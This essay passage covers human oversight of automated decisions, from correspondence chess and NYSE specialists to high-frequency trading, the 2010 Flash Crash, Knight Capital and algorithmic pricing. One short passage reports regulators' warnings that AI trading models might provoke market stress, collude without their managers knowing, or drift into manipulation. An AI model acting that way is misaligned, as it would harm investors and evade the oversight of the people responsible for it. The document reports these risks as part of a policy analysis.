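Freestyle results can't show whether people fell behind because they were slow or because they had nothing left to add, but correspondence chess can. Players exchange moves over months or years, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. In the world championship finals that began in 2009 and 2015, each player had 50 days for every ten moves. At that pace, a person can check the engine's choice as carefully as they like, and a rival gains nothing by moving faster.

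Even so, wins have almost disappeared. The champions of those two finals won six and three of their 16 games, according to ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and its *World Championship 29 Final*. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that Jon Edwards of the United States took the 32nd title with only two wins. One of the opponents he beat seems to have entered the wrong move by mistake, and the other forfeited nearly all his games. The remaining 120 games of that final produced one ordinary win.

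ICCF's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) records 126 draws and ten wins in the 33rd final, which ended in August 2025. All ten wins came about because the former champion Aleksandr Dronov died during the event. The ten players who received those wins had drawn all their other games and shared the title. The six who drew with Dronov finished half a point behind.

| Final | Years | Champion's wins in 16 games |
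|---|---|---|
| 24th | 2009–2011 | 6 |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 3 |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 2 (a clerical error and a forfeit) |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 1 each for ten champions (an opponent's death) |

During the 33rd final, Uri Blass wrote in a forum thread opened by Jouni (2023), *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, that the final's only win might come from a player miscopying an engine's move. Blass believed that all the players checked their moves with Stockfish. They could still choose a move it had not suggested, as long as it did not rate the move as a mistake.

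Edwards thinks he contributed more than that. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023), he says the new opening ideas and long manoeuvres in his recent games were "computer checked but human inspired and directed". He considers engines weak at long-term planning when the pawns are locked in place. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) gives an example from an older game, in which a published opening guide and the engines of the time favoured castling. That move kept an extra pawn but led to a drawn endgame. Edwards moved a rook instead and won the endgame. The engines missed the difference between the two moves because it lay too far ahead for them to calculate.

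Edwards had less success in the world final. Against Sergey Osipov, he planned to lure a black pawn down the board and then attack on the other side. He spent dozens of moves getting the pawn to advance its first few squares. Forcing the next advance would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, long enough for his opponent to claim a draw. He tried another plan, and the game was drawn. According to The Spectator, Edwards spent thousands of hours on the final without winning a game. He blames the newer engines, which evaluate positions with neural networks, and writes that such slow manoeuvring may be the main hope people have left.

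The most likely explanation for these draws is that people no longer know enough to improve on the engine, even with days to think about each move. If careful human thought could regularly find winning plans that engines miss, some of the 120 games that did not involve Dronov should have had a winner. But the draws do not prove that humans contribute nothing. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, even a real improvement may not change the result. The final also includes no engine playing without a human, so the two cannot be compared directly.

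People remain in correspondence chess because the federation awards its titles to people. They remain in ordinary tournaments because organisers forbid engines during play. The International Computer Games Association has ended its championship for chess programs after 50 years. It estimated the best programs' rating at about 3600 points, up from 1600 in 1974, and saw no research value in making them stronger.

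### Beyond the chessboard

Choosing a chess move is a decision task, so the later chess results fit the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that human-AI pairs did worse on such tasks than the better of the two alone. The review also found gains in creative work, but from far fewer experiments.

In the review, adding a person to a stronger AI tended to worsen its results, but in the earlier chess results centaurs kept beating engines for years after engines had overtaken the best human players. Practice probably explains much of the difference. The freestyle players had spent years learning where each engine went wrong and compared several engines before they moved, whereas someone in an experiment may have first used the system that day. A bank could therefore help its reviewers improve on the machine's decisions by training them on its known weaknesses. The experiments in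 the review date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they tested much weaker AI than today's. If chess is a guide, such training helps only while the machine still has weaknesses that a person can recognise.

Edwards calls correspondence chess the canary in the coal mine and expects accountants, doctors and lawyers to come under similar stress within a decade. Gwern has drawn a harsher conclusion, which *Gwern about centaurs*, a post by avturchin (2018), sums up as the view that no useful pairing of person and machine will last more than ten years. The pairing lasted somewhat longer in chess, where centaurs still had a small lead in 2014, sixteen years after León. One commenter, norswap, objected that nobody can generalise so easily from a game with limited options and full information.

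The objection has merit because the rules of chess fix the goal and the board shows everything that matters. A doctor may learn something from a patient's manner that is not in any record, and a bank's customers may disagree about how much delay to accept for safety. People can contribute such knowledge or goals even when the machine reasons better. Chess engines can also play millions of games and learn from each result, while a bank may not discover for months that it released a fraudulent payment.

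The stakes are also lower in chess. A lost game means one lost point and no harm to anyone else, so tournament results provide very little evidence of how well people catch the rare, very damaging errors that matter most with weapons or payments.

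## How stock exchanges replaced human dealers with machines

In 2003 an investor who wanted to buy IBM shares typically called a brokerage firm, which relayed the order to its broker on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). The floor broker walked to the one spot on the floor where IBM traded. There a specialist, the person the exchange had assigned to the stock, ran the auction that set the price. In 2009 computers matched most orders during the trading day without waiting for a person to act.

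### What a specialist did

Specialists worked at a counter called a trading post, sometimes surrounded by a crowd of brokers. A screen called the Display Book showed them the orders waiting in their stock, according to Mondo Visione's *End of the road or new beginning for NYSE specialists*. A specialist gathered the orders and looked for the price at which buyers wanted as many shares as sellers offered. Everyone then traded at that price, so a small customer got the same price as a large bank. This auction could take up to 30 seconds.

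Specialists also traded with their own money. If many people wanted to sell and few wanted to buy, the specialist was supposed to buy. CNN Money's *The role of specialists at the NYSE* (2001) notes that such trades were a small portion of the total, and that the vast majority matched one customer's order with another's. So a human specialist organised nearly every trade but was only sometimes the buyer or seller.

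Beunza and Millo (2015), in *Blended Automation*, describe how much judgement the specialist's job took. On a visit in 2003, they watched a broker tell the specialist about a large buy order before placing it. The specialist hinted that many others were buying and that the broker might come back later. Anyone trading a large block of shares has to reveal something to find a counterparty, but revealing too much moves the price against them, so brokers relied on specialists to reveal just enough.

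Some of the slowness was deliberate. A former specialist told Beunza and Millo that he used to calm a crowd of sellers by letting each sell a few shares, lowering the price, and pausing to give buyers time to appear.

Specialists could also abuse the arrangement, because they saw orders before anyone else did. In 2003 regulators accused several specialists of trading ahead of their customers, and specialist firms agreed to pay $240 million to settle with the exchange. The scandal weakened the trading floor just as its electronic competitors were growing.

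### Electronic rivals

Island, which opened in 1996, matched buyers and sellers by a fixed rule that put the best price first and, among equal prices, the earliest order. No one had to approve a trade. Other electronic markets with low fees followed, and some were owned by the banks that used them.

By 2007 machines could do most of what people did on the trading floor. Private electronic markets called dark pools let funds trade large blocks without showing their orders to the public. Execution programs cut a large order into small pieces and fed them into the market over time, as a patient broker would. High-frequency trading firms, whose profit depends on reacting within milliseconds or microseconds, offered to buy and sell all day, as specialists did. Unlike specialists, they had no duty to continue when prices became volatile.

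Beunza and Millo's figures show how late the exchange's customers left. The table's middle column gives the NYSE's share of all American trading in NYSE-listed stocks, and the last column gives the share of trading volume that specialists and floor brokers handled.

| Year | NYSE's share of trading | Floor's share of volume |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 80% | 48% |
| 2003 | 78% | 37% |
| 2005 | 76% | 29% |
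| 2006 | 71% | 19% |
| 2007 | 44% | 11% (January to June) |
| 2009 | 27% | 22% |

Nine years after Island opened, the NYSE still had three quarters of the market, partly because an old rule discouraged other markets from trading at a worse price than the NYSE was showing, even if the NYSE took much longer to respond. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted Regulation NMS, which limited this protection to prices that a customer could trade on immediately and automatically. From 2007 the NYSE would have to answer incoming orders within a second, which no human auction could do.

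Beunza and Millo conclude that the exchange automated because the law required it to, not because the technology had become available. They are right about the timing, but the law sped up a change that was already well under way. The floor's share of volume had fallen by two fifths between 2000 and 2005, as small orders went through the exchange's own automatic system.

### The Hybrid Market

The exchange responded with the Hybrid Market, which kept the specialists and let a computer match orders alongside them. The SEC (2006) approved it in March 2006, saying it supported new technology that improved service to investors. A pilot began that May and at one stage covered a single stock, Lucent Technologies. According to the SEC, the exchange used the pilot to raise the limit on automatic orders to one million shares and to make every market order, an instruction to trade at once at the best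 available price, automatic. Investment Executive's *NYSE receives SEC approval for full Hybrid Market rollout* (2006) reported that the exchange added 399 stocks on 6 December and expected to finish the rollout in early January 2007.

*Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2011) studied how the change affected trading. Because the exchange converted its stocks in stages, researchers could look for effects of the switch itself, separate from market-wide conditions. The time needed to carry out a market order fell from ten seconds to less than one. Prices contained less random noise, which made them more accurate, but it cost more to trade immediately.

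The expense comes from a wider bid-ask spread, the gap between the best prices at which a customer can sell and buy. If those prices are $20.00 and $20.02, someone who buys a share and immediately sells it loses two cents. Hendershott and Moulton trace the wider spreads to adverse selection, the risk that whoever accepts your price knows something you don't. A likely mechanism is that, with ten seconds, people on the floor could adjust a price before a better-informed trader took it. Once they had less than a second, dealers needed a wider margin to cover their losses.

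By contrast, the exchange's early figures for the first 109 stocks showed the average quoted spread falling from 16.23 to 14.16 basis points (hundredths of a percent) while the share of trades carried out automatically rose from 29% to 91%, Investment Executive reported. But a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the new system from other changes in the market, so Hendershott and Moulton's result deserves more weight.

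Automation does not always raise trading costs. In early 2003 the exchange began to publish each stock's best prices automatically, a job specialists had done by hand. *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) found that spreads on large stocks then narrowed. Automatic publication gave everyone fresher information, including the dealers who posted prices, whereas the Hybrid Market made it quicker to trade against those dealers.

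The Hybrid Market went badly for the specialists. They were supposed to gather orders for an auction while the computer continuously matched orders in the same stock, and by the time they had found a buyer for an order, it had often traded elsewhere. "The order walks away from you," one of them told Beunza and Millo. When the two researchers returned in 2008, three of the five trading rooms had closed, and one specialist firm had handed back its licence because it thought the licence was worthless. The exchange's computers were also slow, taking 360 milliseconds to process an order while competitors took about ten.

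In October 2008 the SEC approved replacing the specialist with the designated market maker, whose duties appear in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2008). Market makers gave up the specialists' advance look at incoming orders, and in return they could trade more freely for themselves. Like specialists, they could use algorithms. They had to match the best price in the country for at least 10% of the trading day in quieter stocks and 5% in busy ones. The floor's share of volume recovered to 22% in 2009, but by then algorithms did much of its trading.

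All four conditions held for ordinary trading during the day. Faster markets attracted more orders because customers could send them to whichever market responded first. The human dealer was by far the slowest step. The exchange lost more than half its market share in three years, while the cost of a badly priced trade fell mainly on whoever had made it. No rule required every exchange to keep a human in the loop, and the rule that did apply to all of them required speed.

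### From Chicago to New York

Once human dealers were gone, firms competed to have the fastest machine. For example, a market maker's computer in New York might offer to sell shares at $400.01 in a fund that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Futures, which are contracts on the later value of the same index, trade in Chicago. If their price jumps by 0.05%, a share in the fund is now worth about $400.20, and the New York offer is stale because it still reflects the old price.

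News of the jump takes about four milliseconds to travel from Chicago, even at the speed of light. As soon as it arrives, the market maker's computer tries to cancel the offer, and other firms' computers try to accept it. If a rival's message arrives first, the rival buys 1,000 shares at $400.01 and gains about $190, which the market maker loses. If this happens once for every 100,000 shares it sells, the market maker has to charge customers about a fifth of a cent more per share to break even.

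*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) measured how long such openings between Chicago and New York lasted. The median fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the profit on each one stayed about the same. Greater speed changed only which firms made that profit, so every firm had to keep spending to compete. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) gives the example of a $300 million cable that a private company built in 2010. Firms have since turned to microwave links, which are faster.

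A person takes roughly 200 milliseconds to react to something on a screen. Human traders were therefore too slow for the typical trading opportunity even in 2005, and the race that followed was only between machines. Amdahl's law explains why the race began only after people had left the loop. Saving three milliseconds on a cable makes almost no difference if a person then takes ten seconds to approve the order.

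Budish and his colleagues blame the exchanges' rules more than the traders. Exchanges process orders one at a time in the order they arrive, so one firm wins the race to trade even if every firm sees the news at the same instant and has identical equipment. Budish's group proposed frequent auctions instead, for example every tenth of a second.

### Measuring the races in London

Ordinary market records show who won a race but not who lost, because they omit orders that arrive too late. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead used a complete record of the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. The record covered 43 trading days in the late summer and autumn of 2015 and contained about 2.2 billion messages.

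The researchers counted a race when at least two participants sent messages about the same stock at the same price, some succeeded and some failed, and the messages came too close together for one to be a response to another. That window was never longer than 500 microseconds, or half a thousandth of a second.

An average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the first loser's message reached the exchange before the winner's, but small random delays inside the exchange's system reversed the order. A stock's races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22% of the value traded.

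Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and most of the losses, since the same few firms kept racing each other. About 90% of races ended with someone trading at the stale price, and only 10% with whoever had posted that price cancelling it in time. Participants outside the top six had posted the orders for 58% of the shares traded in races, so much of the money went from slower firms to the fastest ones.

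An average race was worth only about £2. Spread over all other trading, the races cost about half a basis point, or £5 on a trade of £100,000. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the cost of trading immediately would be 17% lower without the races. They estimate that races in the world's stock markets are worth about $5 billion a year in total, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined. The global estimate is much less certain than the British one because it assumes that other markets resemble London during those nine weeks.

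These costs are a small part of automation's overall effect. Aquilina and colleagues accept that the move from human to electronic trading has, on the whole, clearly made trading cheaper. Investors gained from that change but seem to have gained little from the later race to save microseconds.

### Where the people went

People moved from approving trades to designing the programs that make them. In 2009 Beunza and Millo observed one of the new market makers as he stood outside his post watching six screens. No broker came by in an hour. The market maker had previously watched the buying and selling and relied on gut feeling to decide when to act. Now an algorithm followed the same strategy, buying when a stock moved more than three dollars from its average price.

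People also set limits in advance. Aquilina and colleagues explain that every order on a modern exchange passes through a gateway that runs risk checks before the order reaches the matching computer. A person may have decided how large an order can be, but a machine applies the limit in microseconds.

Supervisors watch the results and can stop a program that goes wrong. Each trade is over before they see it, so they are out of the loop for individual trades and on the loop only for the program as a whole. They also face the problem Bainbridge found in chemical plants, where operators who rarely ran the process by hand lost the skills they needed to take over. Beunza and Millo doubted that a few short auctions a day would be enough to train the next generation of floor traders.

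### Trading that still runs at human speed

The NYSE kept human-run auctions at the opening and the close. Two of the conditions do not hold for these auctions. The one-second rule applies only between 9.30 and 4.00, and speed earns little when everyone gets the same price at a set time. The auctions also brought the specialists as much as 70% of their income. The auctions can run without people, since the exchange ran them electronically when the pandemic closed its floor for two months in 2020. The exchange also switched a stock to a manual auction if its price moved too far, a safeguard that mattered in the crash of 2010.

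Most investment decisions are slower still. A pension fund may spend weeks deciding whether to own a company's shares for the next ten years. If the races cost it half a basis point, it loses 50 pence on every £10,000 it trades, which is too little to justify skipping its investment committee's review. A poor choice of company could cost it thousands of times more. People at the fund can decide what to buy and let an execution program time the purchases.

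AI agents built on language models are more likely to compete for this slower work than for the races. A language model takes far longer than ten microseconds to produce a word, so the fastest trading still depends on much simpler programs. Reading company reports, choosing shares and adjusting a portfolio take people hours or days, but an agent could do them in minutes.

In the latest survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in November 2024, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey covered all of finance, including customer service and fraud checks, and agents have improved a lot since.

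In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might in future learn that market stress creates chances for profit, and then act to make stress more likely. They might also collude without their managers intending it or knowing about it. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, had raised a similar possibility that February in a speech about hypothetical futures. He said that agents told to maximise profit might all settle on strategies that amount to market manipulation.

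Having a person approve each trade would do little to prevent this kind of harm. A reviewer who saw one order at a time would find nothing wrong, because the manipulation would lie in the pattern of thousands of orders from several firms. Catching it would require someone who could see the whole market and had time to study it.

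## The 2010 Flash Crash, Knight Capital and the limits added afterwards

When people approved each trade, their speed limited how quickly a mistake could spread. Trading programs can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, or react to one another in ways nobody planned. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, such reactions between programs at many firms briefly wiped out about $1 trillion of share value. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital repeated the same mistake for 45 minutes.

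### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the day in a joint report in September 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length.

Share prices were already falling when a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts at 2.32 p.m. in New York on 6 May. It was selling the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it owned against a further fall. It used a program that sold at a pace equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. According to the joint report, the same company had made a sale of this size within the previous year, partly by hand and partly with programs that also considered price and time. The first 75,000 contracts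 in that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

High-frequency trading firms bought many of the first contracts. These firms rarely hold a position for long, so they soon resold the contracts, often to each other. The joint report found that in one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, and CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains that the fund company's program responded by selling more. The program's designers had assumed that heavy trading meant plenty of buyers, which was untrue that afternoon.

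By 2.45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and outstanding buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level. The price then fell 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second, according to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010), who chaired the futures exchange's owner, CME Group. This triggered Stop Logic, an automatic safeguard that pauses trading when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise push the price too far, which for the E-mini meant more than six points. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new starting price. The market steadied at once and soon began to recover. The timing suggests the pause helped, though the low price might have attracted buyers anyway.

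Meanwhile, traders who bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares had spread the fall to the stock market. Schapiro (2010), then chairman of the SEC, told Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost 573 points in five minutes. At 2.47 p.m. it stood 9.16% below the previous day's close. It then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half, and ended the day down 3.2%.

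Some shares fell much further. One opened above $40, traded at one cent and closed above $40. Dealers who did not want to trade had left placeholder bids of a penny, known as stub quotes. Once the real bids had gone, automatic orders to sell at any price matched with these placeholders. Schapiro thought that human involvement would probably have prevented such trades. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made at least 60% away from the earlier price, which affected 286 securities, but a sale at half the earlier price still stood.

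### How far the fast traders were to blame

CME Group rejected the focus on the fund company. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume during the sale (reply reproduced in part by the blog Misunderstood Finance, 2010). But volume is a poor measure of how much a market can absorb if the same contracts keep changing hands.

Kirilenko and colleagues looked instead at what each trader held, using records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May across more than 15,000 accounts. From the first three days of trading, they identified 16 high-frequency traders, who together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Even with the slower dealers included, the total stayed below 6,000, so these firms could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 contracts.

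The researchers also found that the link between price changes and the fast traders' buying and selling was much the same during the fall as on the three days before, while for the slower dealers it changed. The fast traders therefore did not start the crash or switch strategy when it began. But they probably made it worse, because shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts while the price was dropping sharply. The data cannot show how much of that drop their selling caused.

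A supervisor at one of these firms would have seen a program working as usual. The danger came from the combined effect of many such programs, and only the exchange could stop them all at once.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in shares listed on American exchanges. In the summer of 2012 it was updating its order router, the program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

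The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked after the move. The 2012 update was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the update to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

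When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran Power Peg. Without the counter, it kept sending orders after the customers had received all their shares. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost over $460 million when it closed these positions. Spread over the time the fault lasted, that is

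$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute

or about $170,000 a second.

Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Between 8.01 a.m. and the start of trading at 9.30, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Nobody had connected the limit to the router. Given the average rate at which the unwanted positions grew, an automatic stop at $2 million would have triggered within about a second.

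The technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system. The team was on the loop and had the power to stop the router, but its members did not understand what the router was doing, so they lacked what Sterz, Baum and colleagues call epistemic access.

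Having a person approve each customer order would not have helped, since all 212 were genuine. A computer could have caught the fault by comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight needed a human check several days earlier, when the technician copied the code. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have averted the event.

Competition for trading speed does not explain why Knight had no second technician review the update. A review would have added little time to a rollout that took days, and it would not have slowed the router. Knight had a deadline, because the update was for a New York Stock Exchange program that started only four weeks after the SEC approved it, but the SEC did not attribute the error to haste in its order.

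### Limits that act at machine speed

Knight was already subject to Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010 to prevent such accidents. The rule covers brokers that send orders directly to an exchange. Their systems must block orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset financial limit. They must also block apparent duplicates and orders with an implausible price or size.

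The rule also requires each broker to review its controls regularly and its chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's compliance department had decided that the firm met the rule without considering what would happen if the router failed. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that said only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and did not notice that this wording fell short of what the rule required. The approval was nominal even though the chief executive was under no pressure to sign within seconds.

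Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The trading loss was far larger than the penalty and gave other brokers a much stronger reason to improve their controls. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, advice to brokers from the law firm WilmerHale, recommends controls that halt a system when it malfunctions. Exchanges and brokers also use kill switches, which cancel a firm's waiting orders and block new ones.

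During the Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange paused falling stocks for a manual auction, but other exchanges kept trading them automatically. Schapiro reported that some people said orders had simply gone to the faster exchanges, while others said the pause had attracted buyers. In either case, one exchange could not stop the fall by itself.

The SEC therefore sought limits that covered every exchange. Two weeks after the crash, it told Congress that it was working with the exchanges on pauses for individual stocks whose prices moved too far. The first pauses began in June 2010, and price bands replaced them from 2013. Regulators also revised the market-wide halt they had introduced after the 1987 crash. The Dow's 9.16% fall in 2010 had been too small to trigger it. The halt's thresholds are now based on the S&P 500 and start at a 7% fall.

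| Limit | What sets it off | What happens | Time it gives people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before an order reaches the market | An order breaks a preset limit | The broker's computer blocks it | None |
| Stop Logic on E-mini futures, as in 2010 | Automatic orders would move the price more than six points | Trading pauses | 5 seconds |
| Price band on a large stock | The price stays at the edge of its band, usually 5% from its recent average, for 15 seconds | Trading in the stock pauses on every exchange | 5 minutes |
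| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% in a day | All stock trading pauses | 15 minutes |
| Kill switch | A preset threshold, or a person's decision | The firm's orders stop | Until the firm reconnects |

Only the kill switch ever depends on a person to trigger it, and Knight's 45 minutes of erroneous trading show the risk of relying on that person alone. Computers trigger the other limits, which is close to what Bainbridge recommended for failures that develop within seconds.

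Once triggered, the pauses allow some human judgement, and longer pauses allow more. In five seconds a trader can cancel an order but is unlikely to find out why the price fell, so a pause that short mainly gives other programs time to send new orders. CME Group later added a second automatic pause, described in CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic*, which also lasts a few seconds. A five-minute pause is long enough to check the news or call a colleague. During the 15-minute halts, which happened four times in March 2020, a fund's managers can meet and decide whether to keep selling.

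Trading pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, the price bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, mostly in exchange-traded funds, whose shares represent a basket of other securities. Dealers found it harder to value the baskets because trading in so many securities had stopped. Price bands protect only the markets that have them. Kirilenko and colleagues mention another sudden disruption, in US government bonds in October 2014.

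### Attempts to make speed worth less

Other reforms aim to reduce the profit from being first. IEX, a stock exchange since 2016, delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds by sending it through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable. While orders are in the coil, IEX's software, which tracks prices on other exchanges, can cancel or reprice a dealer's outdated offer. The coil alone would not change whether the dealer or another trader acts first, because the dealer's own request to cancel is delayed too.

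Suppose a share's price rises on another exchange, and both the news and a fast trader's order take 200 microseconds to reach IEX. The order then spends another 350 microseconds in the coil, which gives IEX's software time to raise the price of the old offer before the trader can buy at it.

Regulation NMS was an obstacle to this design because it protected only prices that were available immediately. The SEC then interpreted "immediate" to allow very small delays, which its staff defined as less than a millisecond, so IEX's coil qualified. An exchange that gave a person even one second to approve a trade would still lose the protection.

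Several exchanges opposed IEX's application and then planned delays of their own, according to WatersTechnology's *Slowdown Showdown*. NYSE American, a smaller exchange with the same owner as the New York Stock Exchange, introduced a 350-microsecond delay but removed it in 2019. IEX has attracted only a few percent of American share trading.

Its most persistent opponent has been Citadel Securities, a high-frequency trader and market maker that accounts for about 30% of American trading in stock options (contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price). Citadel sued over the SEC's approval of an IEX order type for shares and lost in 2022. When IEX proposed an options exchange with a similar delay, Citadel sued again. It argued that the SEC had not shown that fast traders exploit outdated prices in options, and that the design was unfair. Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue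 Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Citadel's lawyer told the judges the rule "discriminated in favor of one sophisticated set of market participants".

In May 2026, the appeals court rejected these arguments in *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Rosenbaum, 2026). One reason for protecting options dealers is that a change in a single share price may force them to update hundreds or thousands of option prices. According to the opinion, fast traders also cost investors more than $5 billion a year. That figure appears to be Aquilina and colleagues' worldwide estimate for shares, so it does not measure losses in American options. In October, OCC, which settles options trades, announced that it would serve the new exchange (OCC, 2026).

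Citadel has a point that the design helps one group of professionals against another. Supporters of the design reply that dealers who lose less to faster traders can offer everyone better prices, and the evidence from shares mostly supports this. Hu (2018), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, used the fact that IEX moved stocks onto its new exchange in alphabetical order to study the effects of the delay. Trading costs fell on average, with the largest drop for stocks that IEX already traded heavily. The effect on how well prices reflected news was mixed.

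A doctoral thesis by Zhu (2022) also found that IEX's delay improved the market, while NYSE American's made little difference. The two delays were equally long, so the benefit must depend on more than length. A delay may also drive better-informed traders to competing exchanges and raise costs there, an effect that would not show up in a study of the delayed exchange alone.

Budish and colleagues proposed batch auctions, which would go further. An exchange would collect orders for a tenth of a second and then trade them all at one price. In the earlier example, a dealer offers a fund's shares at $400.01 just as news from Chicago makes them worth $400.20. With batch auctions, a rival who is 10 microseconds faster gains an advantage only if the news arrives in the last 10 microseconds before the auction, which is one ten-thousandth of the interval. Otherwise the dealer can cancel the offer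 first. Even if the dealer is too slow, several rivals will usually want the shares, and they must bid against each other until the price approaches $400.20.

No major American exchange has replaced ordinary trading with such auctions. Some European exchanges offer frequent auctions alongside it, while Taiwan's stock exchange replaced its auctions every five seconds with continuous trading in 2020. Exchanges have a financial reason to hesitate, because they sell fast data and connections to firms that compete on speed. Neither reform would return decisions to people, because the IEX delay is more than 500 times shorter than a human reaction, and a tenth of a second between auctions is about half as long as one.

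### Why approval of single trades did not return

Schapiro counted more than 17 million trades in listed shares between 2 and 3 p.m. on the day of the Flash Crash. Checking each one for a minute would have required about 283,000 people working the full hour without a break. Most checks would have been worth very little, because a single bad trade usually costs little and exchanges can cancel the most extreme ones, but the delay would have affected every customer.

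For single trades, the first three conditions therefore still held: faster trading made money, people were the slowest step, and a firm lost less from an occasional bad trade than from making customers wait. No rule required human approval, but the SEC could have imposed one on every American exchange and broker, and no firm would then have lost business to a faster domestic rival. Competition had removed people from these decisions, but the SEC had its own reasons for not bringing them back. It required automatic checks and pauses instead, which kept most of the savings from electronic trading.

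The third condition does not hold in the same way for software changes. A single wrong trade loses little money, but a faulty update cost Knight $460 million, and a careful review would have delayed that update by minutes or hours. A firm that loses more from missed errors than from delay has good reason to require a person's approval for updates, even if it competes in microseconds once the software is running. An exchange can also pause both sides of the market at once, while opposing armies have no equivalent.

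## Retailers that let software set their prices

In spring 2011 a biology laboratory at Berkeley wanted a second copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on how flies develop. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Michael Eisen, who ran the laboratory, kept reloading the page until he worked out how the two sellers' programs were setting their prices, as he recounts in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

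Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

which is a rise of about 26.8%. A book that started at $100 would cost $23.7 million after some 52 rounds, or a little over seven weeks. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97.

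Each rule made some sense by itself. The first seller wanted to charge slightly less than the competition. Eisen guesses that the second did not own the book and planned to buy a copy if an order came in, so it had to charge more than its rival. But neither program had an upper limit. With a starting price of $100 and a limit of $1,000, the rise would have stopped in the tenth round.

A person would have caught this error too, and would have had hours to do it. The sellers had automated their pricing to save work, since one of them sold enough to receive 125,000 customer ratings in a year. They lost at most the sale of one book, whereas Knight Capital's faulty program lost about $170,000 a second.

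### Hourly prices of allergy medicines

Large retailers differ widely in how often they can change a price. For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2021) collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. They call the retailers A to E without revealing which is which.

| Retailer | When it could change prices | Average price of the same product, compared with A |
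|---|---|---|
| A | Several times an hour | – |
| B | Several times an hour | 7% higher |
| C | Once a day, in the early morning | 10% higher |
| D | Once a week, early on Sunday | 28% higher |
| E | Once a week, early on Sunday | 33% higher |

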